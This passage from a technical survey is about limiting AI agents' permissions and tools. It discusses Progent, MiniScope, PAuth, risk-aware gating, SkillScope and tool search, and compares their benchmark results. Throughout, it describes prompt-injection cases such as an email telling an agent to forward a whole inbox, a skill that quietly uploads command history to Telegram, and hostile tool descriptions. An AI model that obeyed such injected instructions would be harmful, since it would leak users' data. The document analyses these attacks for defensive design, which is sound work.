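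Lockdown mode would suit an agent that summarises discussions among a project's maintainers, but it would stop the triage agent from reading bug reports from strangers, which is its job. GitHub's documentation also doesn't include `list_issues` or `search_issues` among the affected operations, so a developer who relies on the mode should check whether those tools still return text from outsiders.

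A milder protection, on by default, removes text that a person wouldn't see on the page, such as invisible characters and hidden parts of code blocks. GitHub's example is a hidden instruction to list the user's private repositories. The filter doesn't remove an attacker's visible instructions, so the triage agent would still read them.

Other settings reduce how much data a tool returns. When the agent looks up a commit (a saved change to the code), the `detail` argument determines whether it gets no information about the changed files, statistics about them (the default), or the full text of every change. A repository search returns a short description of each result unless the agent sets `minimal_output` to false. These defaults save space and keep irrelevant data away from the model, but the model can override them unless the host or a gateway rejects calls that request more.

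### What a subagent inherits

Agents often delegate part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own instructions and context. The triage agent might ask one to search the code for the cause of a reported crash. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority should only shrink as it passes from agent to subagent. If agent a has the set of permissions P(a), its subagent b should satisfy P(b) ⊆ P(a).

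In Claude Code, a subagent inherits nearly all the tools of the main conversation unless its definition narrows them. The code-search helper's definition could include the line `tools: Read, Grep, Glob`, which lets the helper read and search files but not edit them or use any MCP server. Another field, `disallowedTools`, removes tools from the inherited set. The `tools` allowlist is safer, because a subagent with only a denylist also inherits any tools someone later adds to the main conversation.

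A small error in one of these files can give a subagent too many tools or too few. Claude Code ignores unrecognised field names, so a developer who types `tool` instead of `tools` gets a subagent with the full inherited set and no error message. A developer who writes `disallowedTools: Bash(git push *)` to block one command removes the subagent's whole command-line tool. To block only that command, the developer has to add a rule to the general settings, where it also applies to the main conversation.

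Claude Code doesn't guarantee that a subagent has less authority than the main agent. A subagent's definition can include an MCP server that the main conversation lacks, which connects when the subagent starts and disconnects when it finishes. The main agent can't call that server's tools directly, but it can get results from them by delegating to the subagent. A subagent can also have a looser approval setting. If the main conversation asks the user before each file edit, a subagent set to `acceptEdits` can still edit files in the working directory without asking.

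If the main conversation accepts edits automatically or skips permission prompts, its subagents do the same, whatever their definitions specify. A developer who wants to restrict a subagent in such a session therefore has to remove tools from it or add a hook.

Claude Code limits the danger by ignoring the server, hook and approval fields in subagents that come with plugins, so a plugin's author can't use them to widen access. A company's restrictions on MCP servers also cover every subagent. But within those limits, whoever writes a subagent's definition can give it more authority than the agent that calls it has. A developer who has restricted the triage agent should also check which subagents it can start.

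### One agent acting for many users

Many companies run one agent for all their staff, so the data it may access depends on who is asking. The Zuplo post describes an internal agent that accessed files belonging to eight people, on behalf of four others, in under a minute. Three models of access control handle this situation differently.

| Model | Example of a rule | Problem with a shared agent |
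|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Editors may open documents | One role for the agent covers every user's documents |
| Attribute-based | Users may open documents from their own department | The rule needs current facts about each user and document |
| Relationship-based | Alice may view document 42 because her team can view its folder | Someone must keep a record of all these relationships |

Roles work well for a person with a stable job, but an agent may serve many people with different access rights. If the company gives it a role broad enough for all of them, a junior employee could use it to read the finance director's files. A separate role for each combination of user and document would prevent this, but 200 users and 10,000 documents would require two million roles.

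Attribute rules are more flexible and suit conditions that apply to many resources at once, such as the AWS ones on network and time. They are awkward for sharing, because Alice's access to a document may depend on her team, the folder and what someone shared with her yesterday. The application usually keeps these facts in its database, not in her token.

A relationship-based system stores such facts as links in a graph. To decide whether Alice may view document 42, it looks for a path from Alice to her team, from the team to folder 7, and from the folder to the document. Google described this approach in a paper on Zanzibar, which handles permissions in Drive and Calendar. OpenFGA is an open-source version. nate recommends checking the relationship on every call, so that an agent an attacker controls can reach only what the current user already could.

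The check must use the identity of the user the agent is acting for, taken from a verified token. If it uses the agent's own identity, the agent gets the combined access of everyone it serves. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that handles, such as the shopping-basket ID in the third section, need the same check.

Zuplo sells a product for this. According to its blog post, the relationship check was in beta in June 2026 and available only to enterprise customers, who also had to supply the database of relationships and connect the check to their MCP traffic. Zuplo recommends that most teams start with a short tool list and tokens that work at only one server.

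Relationship checks also don't limit an agent to its task. If Alice can read 3,000 documents and asks for a summary of document 42, the check allows the agent to read all 3,000. The models work better in combination. Del Rosario and colleagues treat a role as a lasting outer limit on what an agent may ever do, with narrower permissions for each step inside it. AWS likewise puts broad limits on the agent's role, rules about the user on the user's identity and limits for one operation on the temporary credential. Let A be the actions that the agent's role allows, U those that the user may perform and T those that the task needs. The agent should then be able to perform only

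A ∩ U ∩ T.

For Alice's request, A might include reading any document, U reading her 3,000 documents, and T reading only document 42. Administrators can define A once and update U as people change teams. T changes with every request. A developer can write it by hand for a fixed job such as triage, but not for an assistant that takes any question from 200 people.

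## Can the permissions a task needs be worked out automatically?

For an assistant that takes any request, software has to work out the necessary permissions each time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email headed "TODOs for the week". From the request alone, software can determine only that the agent needs to find the email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack, which requires one tool for reading the mailbox and another for posting.

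Software that derives permissions from the request alone would stop this job halfway. If it also uses the email's contents, it has the same problem as with GitLab issue 745 in the first section, because helpful and harmful text can change the task in the same way. Here, one of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The software has to allow the tools needed for the TODO list and refuse the one needed for the injected instruction, or leave the choice to a person.

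### Rules that a model writes and revises

A policy in Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, with conditions on the arguments. One rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules, starting with those that forbid calls, and blocks any call that matches none. The agent receives an error explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

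People can write these rules by hand, and an organisation can add permanent ones that apply to every task. For individual requests, a language model writes them in four steps:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a first policy. For the TODO email, this allows only a search for that sender and subject.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need to change. At this point it sees the request and the call, but not the result.
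3. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new policy with the old one. Progent adopts the new policy automatically if it allows nothing extra. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

Progent adopts a new policy without approval only if the current policy already allows every call the new one would allow. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, unlike the scopes a client requests under MCP's union rule, which can only grow. In the example, adding the mailbox and Slack tools requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack handle, Progent can automatically limit messages to that handle. If the injection leads the model to add an email-sending tool, the solver flags this and the approver can refuse it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical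 Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the wider policy.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that several of these projects use. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel, and an office with email, calendars and files. An attacker plants instructions in the data that the tools return, such as a message or web page, to try to make the agent carry out a different task. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's tasks, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

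Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of the user's tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, a similar test with ten scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

These tests used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, now several generations old, as both the agent and the policy writer. Shi and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, as the agent. Only 6.8% of the attacks on it succeeded without a defence and 0.5% with Progent, so the absolute benefit was much smaller.

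The 1.0% figure also depends more on the quality of the model's policies than on the solver's guarantee. To imitate a careless user, the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which removes the guarantee. When they kept the first policy fixed for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, so most of the protection came from a policy written before the model read any hostile text. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would recognise a malicious address and never allow payments to unrestricted recipients.

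Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but that doesn't show how many tasks would have interrupted a user. On AgentDojo, the researchers also let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the experiment tested limits on harmful actions and provided little evidence about the unneeded reading that OverAct measured.

One defence compared with Progent asks a model to choose the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. It let through more attacks and interfered with more legitimate tasks than Progent, because it doesn't check a tool call's arguments. If a task includes one payment, this defence has to allow payments to anyone or to nobody.

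### Finding the smallest set of scopes for a plan

Many services already divide their operations into OAuth scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to calculate permissions without asking a model to choose them. The system takes the operations that each scope permits from the service's public documentation. It then places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the operations it permits are a subset of the other's.

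When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that permits the whole plan. If x(v) is 1 when the solver selects scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v),

provided that at least one selected scope permits each call. The cost of a scope depends on how many operations it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best total, because one call may have several suitable scopes. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations.

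MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have. The user can grant them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope never gives the agent the user's real credentials. The agent sends each call with a session token, and MiniScope adds the credentials only if the granted scopes permit the call. At the end of the session, it discards everything except the permanent grants.

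The set of scopes with the lowest total weight may not be the least privileged. Suppose scopes X and Y each permit five operations, three of which they share. A broader scope Z permits all seven of their distinct operations and also permits deleting calendars. If each scope's weight is the number of operations it permits, X and Y total 10 and Z totals 8, so the solver would choose Z even though it allows deletion. Developers can choose different weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Two sets of scopes could have the same total weight but expose different data.

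The hierarchy also compares only operations, not the data they apply to. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. Both permit the same operations, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent, although the user's own events are likely to be more private.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plan and documentation. GPT-5 came closest, choosing scopes that permitted 3% to 12% more operations on average than the solver's. Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, permitted 28% to 119% more. Some models also chose scopes that were insufficient for the plan. Requests involving several applications were the hardest. These figures treat the solver's answer as correct, so they depend on what the solver was set to minimize.

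The researchers also used the solver to check the built-in connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to popular services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes covering 50 operations, including deleting emails, when 32 would have been enough for its read-only tools. A product's list of tools doesn't change with each request, so its developer could run this check once and correct the scopes.

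MiniScope added little delay to tasks involving several applications, raising the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. The approvals might bother users more than the delay. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious the user was. Language models generated the requests and played one of the users, so real people might respond differently.

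MiniScope's evaluation included no attacks. MiniScope works out the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may not match what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that this requires full access to Gmail. The user then has to notice that a reply shouldn't need that much access. The user refuses, and the task ends without the agent sending the reply.

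### Deriving limits from the wording of the request

A scope usually names an operation, such as making transfers, without specifying the amount or the recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer scopes can't solve this, because some values aren't known in advance. For example, if a user writes, "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account," the payment amount depends on the balance. Their system, PAuth, treats the request itself as the authorization, and each server works out which calls the request implies.

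1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model can't access the web or other outside data. If it still hasn't produced a valid program after two retries, the bank authorizes nothing.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the bank's own call. For Chase, this is a transfer to Citi of one quarter of the Citi balance, provided that the balance exceeds $1,000.
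4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, called an envelope, that states which call produced the figure.
5. The agent requests the transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi.

If injected text causes the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to make that exact payment. The banks don't have to trust the agent, but they rely on their models to translate the request correctly, on Citi to report the balance truthfully, and on the user to have read the request before signing it.

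In another example, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's rule searches recent transactions for an incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund only to its sender, so the agent can't substitute another account. But the rule takes the first match, so a stranger who had also just sent the user 10.00 might receive the refund, even though every server had followed the rule.

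Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 95 tasks adapted from AgentDojo and five new shopping tasks. They also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't require, with changes such as a different recipient or a skipped budget check, and PAuth flagged them all. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 omitted a detail or referred to information elsewhere. One, for example, asked to update the rent without stating the new amount. After the researchers added this information to the requests, all 100 tasks ran without interruption.

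GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did the translation in the reported runs, and three newer models also produced correct programs on parts of the benchmark. The average model cost per task ranged from $0.002 to $0.038, and each server incurs this cost separately. Every participating server also receives the full text of the request. It needs this text to check the agent, but the text may reveal unrelated plans.

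Surapani and colleagues object that dividing a task this way can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could request more than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. A request to transfer $100 to Bob is clear, yet OAuth would still grant permission to transfer any amount to anyone. They are right that resolving ambiguity wouldn't narrow OAuth's permissions. But their results show that PAuth needs clear wording to run unattended, since 29 tasks required the user's attention until the researchers rewrote them.

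### The TODO email under Progent and PAuth

The two systems handle the TODO email differently. The Progent column below follows Shi and colleagues' example, and the PAuth column applies Sharma and colleagues' rules to the same request.

| Stage | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Allows a search for the named email | Allows a search for the named email |
| The agent reads the TODO list | The model proposes tools for the mailbox and Slack, and someone must approve them | The agent writes out a fuller request for the user to sign, or the servers ask about each later call |
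| The agent reads the 20 most recent messages | Allows it under the approved policy | Allows it if the signed request includes it |
| The agent posts the summary | Allows any text, but only to the user's own handle | Checks the recipient, then asks the user to approve the text |
| An injection asks for the inbox to go to a stranger | Blocks it unless someone approves a wider policy | Asks the user about that email |

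PAuth and Progent differ most in how they handle the summary. Under PAuth, the text a language model will write can't be known in advance, so no summary matches the server's rule and the server has to ask the user. Progent's rule accepts any text, so it would allow the agent to post a summary that is misleading or contains confidential details. PAuth's stricter check makes more sense for payments than for routine messages, where the user would have to approve every piece of generated text.

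### Showing only the tools needed next

Another approach treats a request as a planning problem. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes causal minimal tool filtering, which records what must be true before each tool can run and what becomes true afterwards. It uses these records to find a sequence of tool calls that leads from the current state to the user's goal, and shows the model only the tools needed next.

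This can still expose a dangerous tool if it offers the shortest route. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, therefore add a risk level to each tool and a list of facts that must hold before the model can see it. For example, `send_email` is high-risk and requires a confirmed recipient. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, repeats the following procedure at each step:

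1. Find the route to the goal with the lowest score.
2. Take the tools that could run next on that route.
3. Hide any medium- or high-risk tool whose required facts aren't yet established.
4. If no tools remain, show the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing fact. If there isn't one, ask for outside help.

The score of a route is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, where a medium-risk tool counts as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. The operator chooses λ, and the software picks the route with the lowest score. Suppose one high-risk tool could reach the goal in one step, while a safe route takes four. With λ = 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe one scores 4. The software picks the risky route but then has to hide the tool, so the task fails. With λ = 2, the risky route scores 9, so the software picks the safe one.

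If the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, `send_email` appears only after the agent has found and read her message and written a draft. If the user wants only a summary, no step requires sending an email, so the tool stays hidden.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, their own benchmark of 182 simulated tasks. They first used a simple program that follows every injected instruction if the required tool is visible. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. Causal filtering alone reduced the attack success rate to 25%, and risk-aware gating with λ = 2 reduced it to zero without causing any tasks to fail. With λ = 0.5, half the tasks that needed a high-risk tool failed.

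They then gave the filtered tool lists to seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made the attacker's call in 25% of trials under causal filtering and in none under risk-aware gating. The lack of variation suggests that the test measured the filters more than the models, which had few tools to choose from. Risk-aware gating used about 17% more tokens per task, partly because it sometimes adds a confirmation step.

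The experiment also skipped one of the hardest parts of the problem, inferring the goal from the user's request. A real system would have to do this, but the researchers wrote each task's starting state and goal by hand. Gating also depends on accurate tool records. If a tool described as read-only also sends data elsewhere, the software will expose the tool too freely.

According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM addresses that risk by reconstructing and verifying the tools' interfaces before the agent starts work. It then filters the tools at each step and checks calls against the task's current status. Its developers evaluated it on AgentDojo's attacks.

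### Analysing skills before they run

A skill is a package of written instructions, and sometimes program code, that shows an agent how to do a particular kind of job. It can lead the agent to do more than the user asked. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks periods of focused work and charts them. When a user asks to see the last seven days, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with details of the computer and its command history.

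Wu and colleagues classify a sensitive action as over-privileged if the request doesn't permit it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. The same action can therefore be acceptable for one request and excessive for another. For example, uploading a report is fine if the user asked for that, but not if they wanted only a local summary. Their system, SkillScope, tests skills in three stages.

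It first combines a skill's written instructions and code into a graph that shows which actions depend on others, and marks the actions that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates a range of user requests from the graph. For each request, it checks whether the user permitted the marked action, and runs the skill again without that action to see whether the task still succeeds. Finally, it rewrites the skill so that actions confirmed as excessive run only when a request calls for them.

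SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53% on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them over-privileged. The score combines the share of over-privileged skills it found with the share of flagged skills that were over-privileged. The researchers then examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. In a separate test, the rewritten skills triggered 88.56% fewer excessive actions and still completed every task.

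A marketplace can run this analysis before publishing a skill, so users don't have to wait for it or approve anything. But SkillScope can only test the requests it generates and the behaviour it observes. Its first stage also relies on the publisher's statement of the skill's purpose, so a publisher who described the Telegram upload as a feature might avoid suspicion at that stage.

### Does the policy writer become the weak point?

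Zhu and colleagues object to systems like Progent because a policy written by a model could be as unreliable as the model it is meant to restrain. Even when it sees only trusted text, the model writing the policy can misread the request or ignore an instruction to grant as little as possible. Their comparison supports the objection, since even GPT-5 sometimes chose broader scopes than necessary when given the plan and the documentation.

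As a defence, Progent limits what the model reads and what it can change on its own. The model writes the first policy before it sees any tool results, and the solver detects every later expansion. But the solver only compares a new policy with the old one, so it cannot detect that the first policy is too broad. A harmful expansion also still takes effect if the user approves it.

PAuth also uses a model, but only to translate the request before the task starts. Sharma and colleagues argue that injected text can't reach this model because it has no access to outside data. A mistranslation would usually block a legitimate call, since a harmful call gets through only if its arguments match the mistaken rule. The argument is strong for payments, because a random error is unlikely to produce an attacker's account number. However, the model does read the tool descriptions from every connected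 server, so a hostile server could try to hide an instruction in one. Progent's policy writer also reads tool descriptions.

MiniScope replaces the policy writer with a solver, but a model still writes the plan that the solver works from. If that plan is manipulated, the solver will correctly calculate the permissions it requires, but they will be excessive, and only the user can refuse them. In risk-aware gating, the tool records take the place of a policy writer. Iyer and Babu state that the protection collapses if an attacker can forge the facts that unlock a tool. In their benchmark, reading an email establishes the approval to delete it. They specify that such approvals must come from verified data or the user, never from the email's text, but a developer could easily overlook that distinction. SkillScope addresses this problem by removing an action and testing what happens, instead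 of relying only on a judgement about the skill's description.

Two other designs restrict the policy writer more tightly. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents. It sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and subagents can receive permissions only within that ceiling. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) doesn't infer permissions at all. It uses permissions that a person has reviewed for each task, and the model can't expand them.

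The objection is correct that automatic methods move the trust elsewhere, but they can still improve security if an attacker has less influence over the policy writer than over the agent. Progent's results with a fixed initial policy support this, because the same older model resisted far more attacks when it wrote its permissions before reading the hostile text. The policy writer's mistakes also do less damage within limits it can't change. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining a classifier that judges the task with a ceiling for each role and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. A ban on combining file access with outgoing email, for example, would still apply if the classifier misjudged a request.

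### Which results can be compared?

The headline figures measure different things, so they can't rank the systems.

| System | Test | Main result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Strict limits on reading |
| MiniScope | Simulated requests to ten real services | GPT-5 permitted 3–12% more operations than the solver | Attacks |
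| PAuth | 100 tasks and 634 unwanted calls, with GPT-4.1 | Flagged all the unwanted calls | Attacks on a working agent |
| Risk-aware gating | RiskGate with seven models | Attackers' calls fell from 25% to 0% | Inferring the goal from the request |
| SkillScope | 200 labelled skills | F1 score of 94.53% | Requests it didn't generate |

Even the two results based on AgentDojo aren't comparable. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with attacks that had to fool the agent before they could succeed, while Sharma and colleagues sent the unwanted calls to PAuth directly. Shi and colleagues also excluded two of AgentDojo's attacks, in which the attacker persuades the agent to choose a different hotel, because no limit on tool calls could distinguish that choice from a legitimate one.

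The two tests also rest on opposite assumptions about the user. Progent's 1.0% is based on someone approving every request for wider permissions. PAuth never refuses a call outright, so its perfect score depends on counting a question to the user as a success. A user who approved everything would let all 634 calls through.

Comparisons within each paper are more informative because they use the same tasks. In these comparisons, Progent's rules on arguments worked better than removing whole tools, a solver chose narrower scopes than the models did (by the solver's own measure of cost), and adding risk levels to causal filtering closed a gap in RiskGate. They don't establish how the systems would perform with real users or current models.

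Surapani and colleagues recommend judging such systems on false denials, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing access controls and the quality of the audit record, as well as on attacks prevented. If only prevented attacks counted, a system that blocked every call would get a perfect score. To guard against this, Iyer and Babu measure how often their filter hides a tool that the task needs, and Sharma and colleagues count the legitimate tasks that trigger a question.

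Permissions can also be judged by how long they last. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission exists. MiniScope can check each call correctly and still fail to maintain least privilege over time. If a user chooses "Always allow" for a scope that one task needs, every later call within that scope is authorized, and the agent still has the permission months after the task has ended.

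## How should unused tools and prompts be found and removed?

Tools, like permissions, can outlast their purpose. A developer connects a chat server for one project, and a year later the host still offers the model all of that server's tools. Pruning means removing what a workflow no longer needs. It frees space in the model's context and leaves the model fewer wrong tools to choose from. It also removes tool descriptions and prompt templates written by the server's author, which may contain hostile instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues class MCP descriptions as instructions brought in from outside, and the model reads a tool's description even if it never calls the tool.

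### What a long tool list costs

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the size, in tokens, of the tool definitions in a typical five-server setup. These tokens are the word fragments that models process and companies charge for, not access tokens.

| Server | Tools | Approximate tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
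| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

Removing Slack's 11 tools would save almost as many tokens as removing GitHub's 35, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions use. Anthropic saw definitions reach 134,000 tokens in one of its own setups. Anthropic's *Tool search*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, gives a lower estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools. A developer should therefore measure how many tokens their own tool list uses.

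The host sends the definitions again with every request, because a model retains nothing between requests. A job with 20 requests would process these 55,000 tokens 20 times, or 1.1 million tokens, although providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this adds to the cost of a real job. They gave seven agent programs the same six-step task in a GitHub repository. Five ran it both with GitHub's 44-tool MCP server and with only a command line. In 13 paired comparisons, the MCP run cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command-line run.

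The choice of agent program had a larger and steadier effect. Even with no MCP server attached, the other five programs cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two with no MCP support. The study covers only one task, and most configurations ran once, but it suggests that pruning the tool list won't save much if the agent program is wasteful.

Models can also choose tools less accurately when the list is long. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models with lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools, and all three lost about 10 percentage points between the shortest list and the longest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. These are older models built for low cost. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that accuracy declines at 30 to 50 tools for Anthropic's current models.

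Newer models still retrieve too many tools. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a test built on six successive versions of a tool collection, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 90.36% of the relevant tools, but only 19.90% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. Performance improved when the researchers limited the list to the task's subject area, and again when they left only relevant tools from the current version. Also giving the model the correct sequence of calls did not improve performance further, which suggests that it had more trouble choosing tools than planning.

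A list can also be too short to include the right tool. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, score a shortlist by comparing it with luck. If the shortlist shows K of N tools and one of them is correct, a random choice would include it with probability K/N. The score, in bits, is

log₂(P / (K/N)),

where P is how often the shortlist really includes the correct tool. With 370 tools, a fixed shortlist of 50 included it 90.8% of the time. A small program trained to choose the length for each request reached 90.3% with an average of 7.4 tools. That works out at roughly 5.5 bits for the short lists and 2.7 for the long one.

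Short lists of a fixed length fail on unusual requests. On a second benchmark, always showing five tools gave slightly better overall coverage than adjusting the length of the list (64.7% against 61.9%). But when the search ranked the correct tool between sixth and twentieth, a list of five could never include it, while the adjustable list included it 16.7% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the final choice, it picked the right tool in 93.1% of cases with adjustable lists and 87.1% with lists of five.

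### Loading tools on demand

Tool search leaves most tool definitions out of the context until the model looks for them. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks tools with `defer_loading: true`, and the model starts with a search tool and a few tools it uses often. When it needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred ones. The service then adds the full definitions of the matches to the conversation, up to five by default.

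Anthropic reports that tool search cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 in a setup with more than 50 tools. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that tool search reduced total token use by 47% on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers and left accuracy unchanged. This reduction is smaller than Anthropic's partly because it covers the whole task, not just the tool definitions. The unchanged accuracy may mean that long tool lists distract newer models less, but the companies ran different tests on their own products.

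The technique has spread quickly among coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, found it only in Claude Code in April 2026. By July, Codex, Hermes and OpenCode had their own versions. Hermes uses it only when the definitions of its MCP and plugin tools would fill more than 10% of the context window. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent also uses it only above a threshold, and GitHub's *Tool search* describes a setting that always keeps a chosen server's tools loaded.

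Products differ in how much of a deferred tool's definition they leave out of the context. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still sees each deferred function's name and description, so the token saving comes mostly from leaving out its parameters. If the developer groups functions or defers a whole MCP server, the model at first sees only the description of the group or server. OpenAI recommends fewer than 10 functions in a group. For a developer worried about hostile descriptions, grouping matters more than the token saving, because otherwise every function's description remains in the context.

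A gateway can do something similar for any client by replacing the server's list with two general tools, one that searches for tools and one that runs the tools found. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) used this design for a collection of more than 18,000 tools, whose definitions would not fit in a model's context. *TSCG* (2026) cites a 70% to 97% reduction in initial tokens for Atlassian's version. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that matching requests to tool descriptions by meaning saved over 99% of the definition tokens with 121 tools.

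The model can also write code that calls the tools, which keeps their results out of the context. Anthropic gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. Ordinary calls would pass more than 2,000 expense items through the model, while a script would return only the two or three names. On complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. An instruction hidden in an expense item would also stay out of the context, unless the script printed that item.

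Some models do badly when they call tools by writing code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared this method with ordinary tool calls on 309 tasks. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10.6 points. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 19.7 and 26.9 points, so a developer who uses an older or smaller model should test it before switching to code.

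### Why on-demand loading leaves permissions unchanged

With tool search, the model can still find and call every tool in the catalogue. Anthropic notes that the developer still sends every definition with each request. If a job needs three of the 58 tools in the five-server setup, the over-privilege ratio from the fifth section is 55/58, or 94.8%, with or without tool search. An injected instruction to email a file could lead the model to search for an email tool, load it and use it.

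The user might not be asked to approve a tool before it runs. The example in Anthropic's guide defers loading a server's tools and approves all of them in advance with a wildcard. This is convenient for a demonstration, but a developer who copies it shortens the context and also removes the approval safeguard. Search also gives server authors some influence over which tools the model loads. Anthropic advises them to put common keywords in descriptions so that more searches find their tools, and a hostile author can do the same.

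Tool search through a gateway is only as restrictive as the gateway's access policy. MuleSoft's *MCP Tools Progressive Disclosure Policy*, for gateways on MCP revisions up to June 2025, filters search results by what each caller may use. Without an access policy, the search covers the full catalogue. The gateway also has to translate a call to `invoke_tool` back into the real tool's name before it checks access. Otherwise, it checks only whether the caller may use `invoke_tool`, and any caller who may can run every other tool.

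Filtering tools by permission, as Okta's server does, both shortens the list and reduces authority. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* (2026) estimates that this removes more than 90% of visible tools in some cases. The estimate comes from Okta's own model, which assumes a mix of users and uses no customer data. An administrator with access to everything would still see every tool, whatever the job.

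### A pruning procedure

Consider a hypothetical accounts agent that pays invoices, emails customers about late payments and files the company's annual return. Its developer can prune it in six steps:

1. List every tool, prompt template, resource and scope the agent has. Beside each one, write the job that needs it and the person responsible for that job.
2. Record what the agent uses over a period that includes rare jobs.
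3. Disable anything that has no job, but keep its settings so that someone can restore it in minutes.
4. Revoke the scopes and credentials that only the disabled items needed.
5. Run each job again, including the rare ones, and check that the server now refuses calls to the disabled tools.
6. Delete the disabled items after a waiting period, and set a date for the next review.

The length of time that tool calls need to be recorded is easy to underestimate. If a tool is needed at random, r times a year on average, the chance that a w-year log contains no call to it is e^(−rw).

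| Average use | No calls in 30 days | No calls in 90 days | No calls in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Once a quarter | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |

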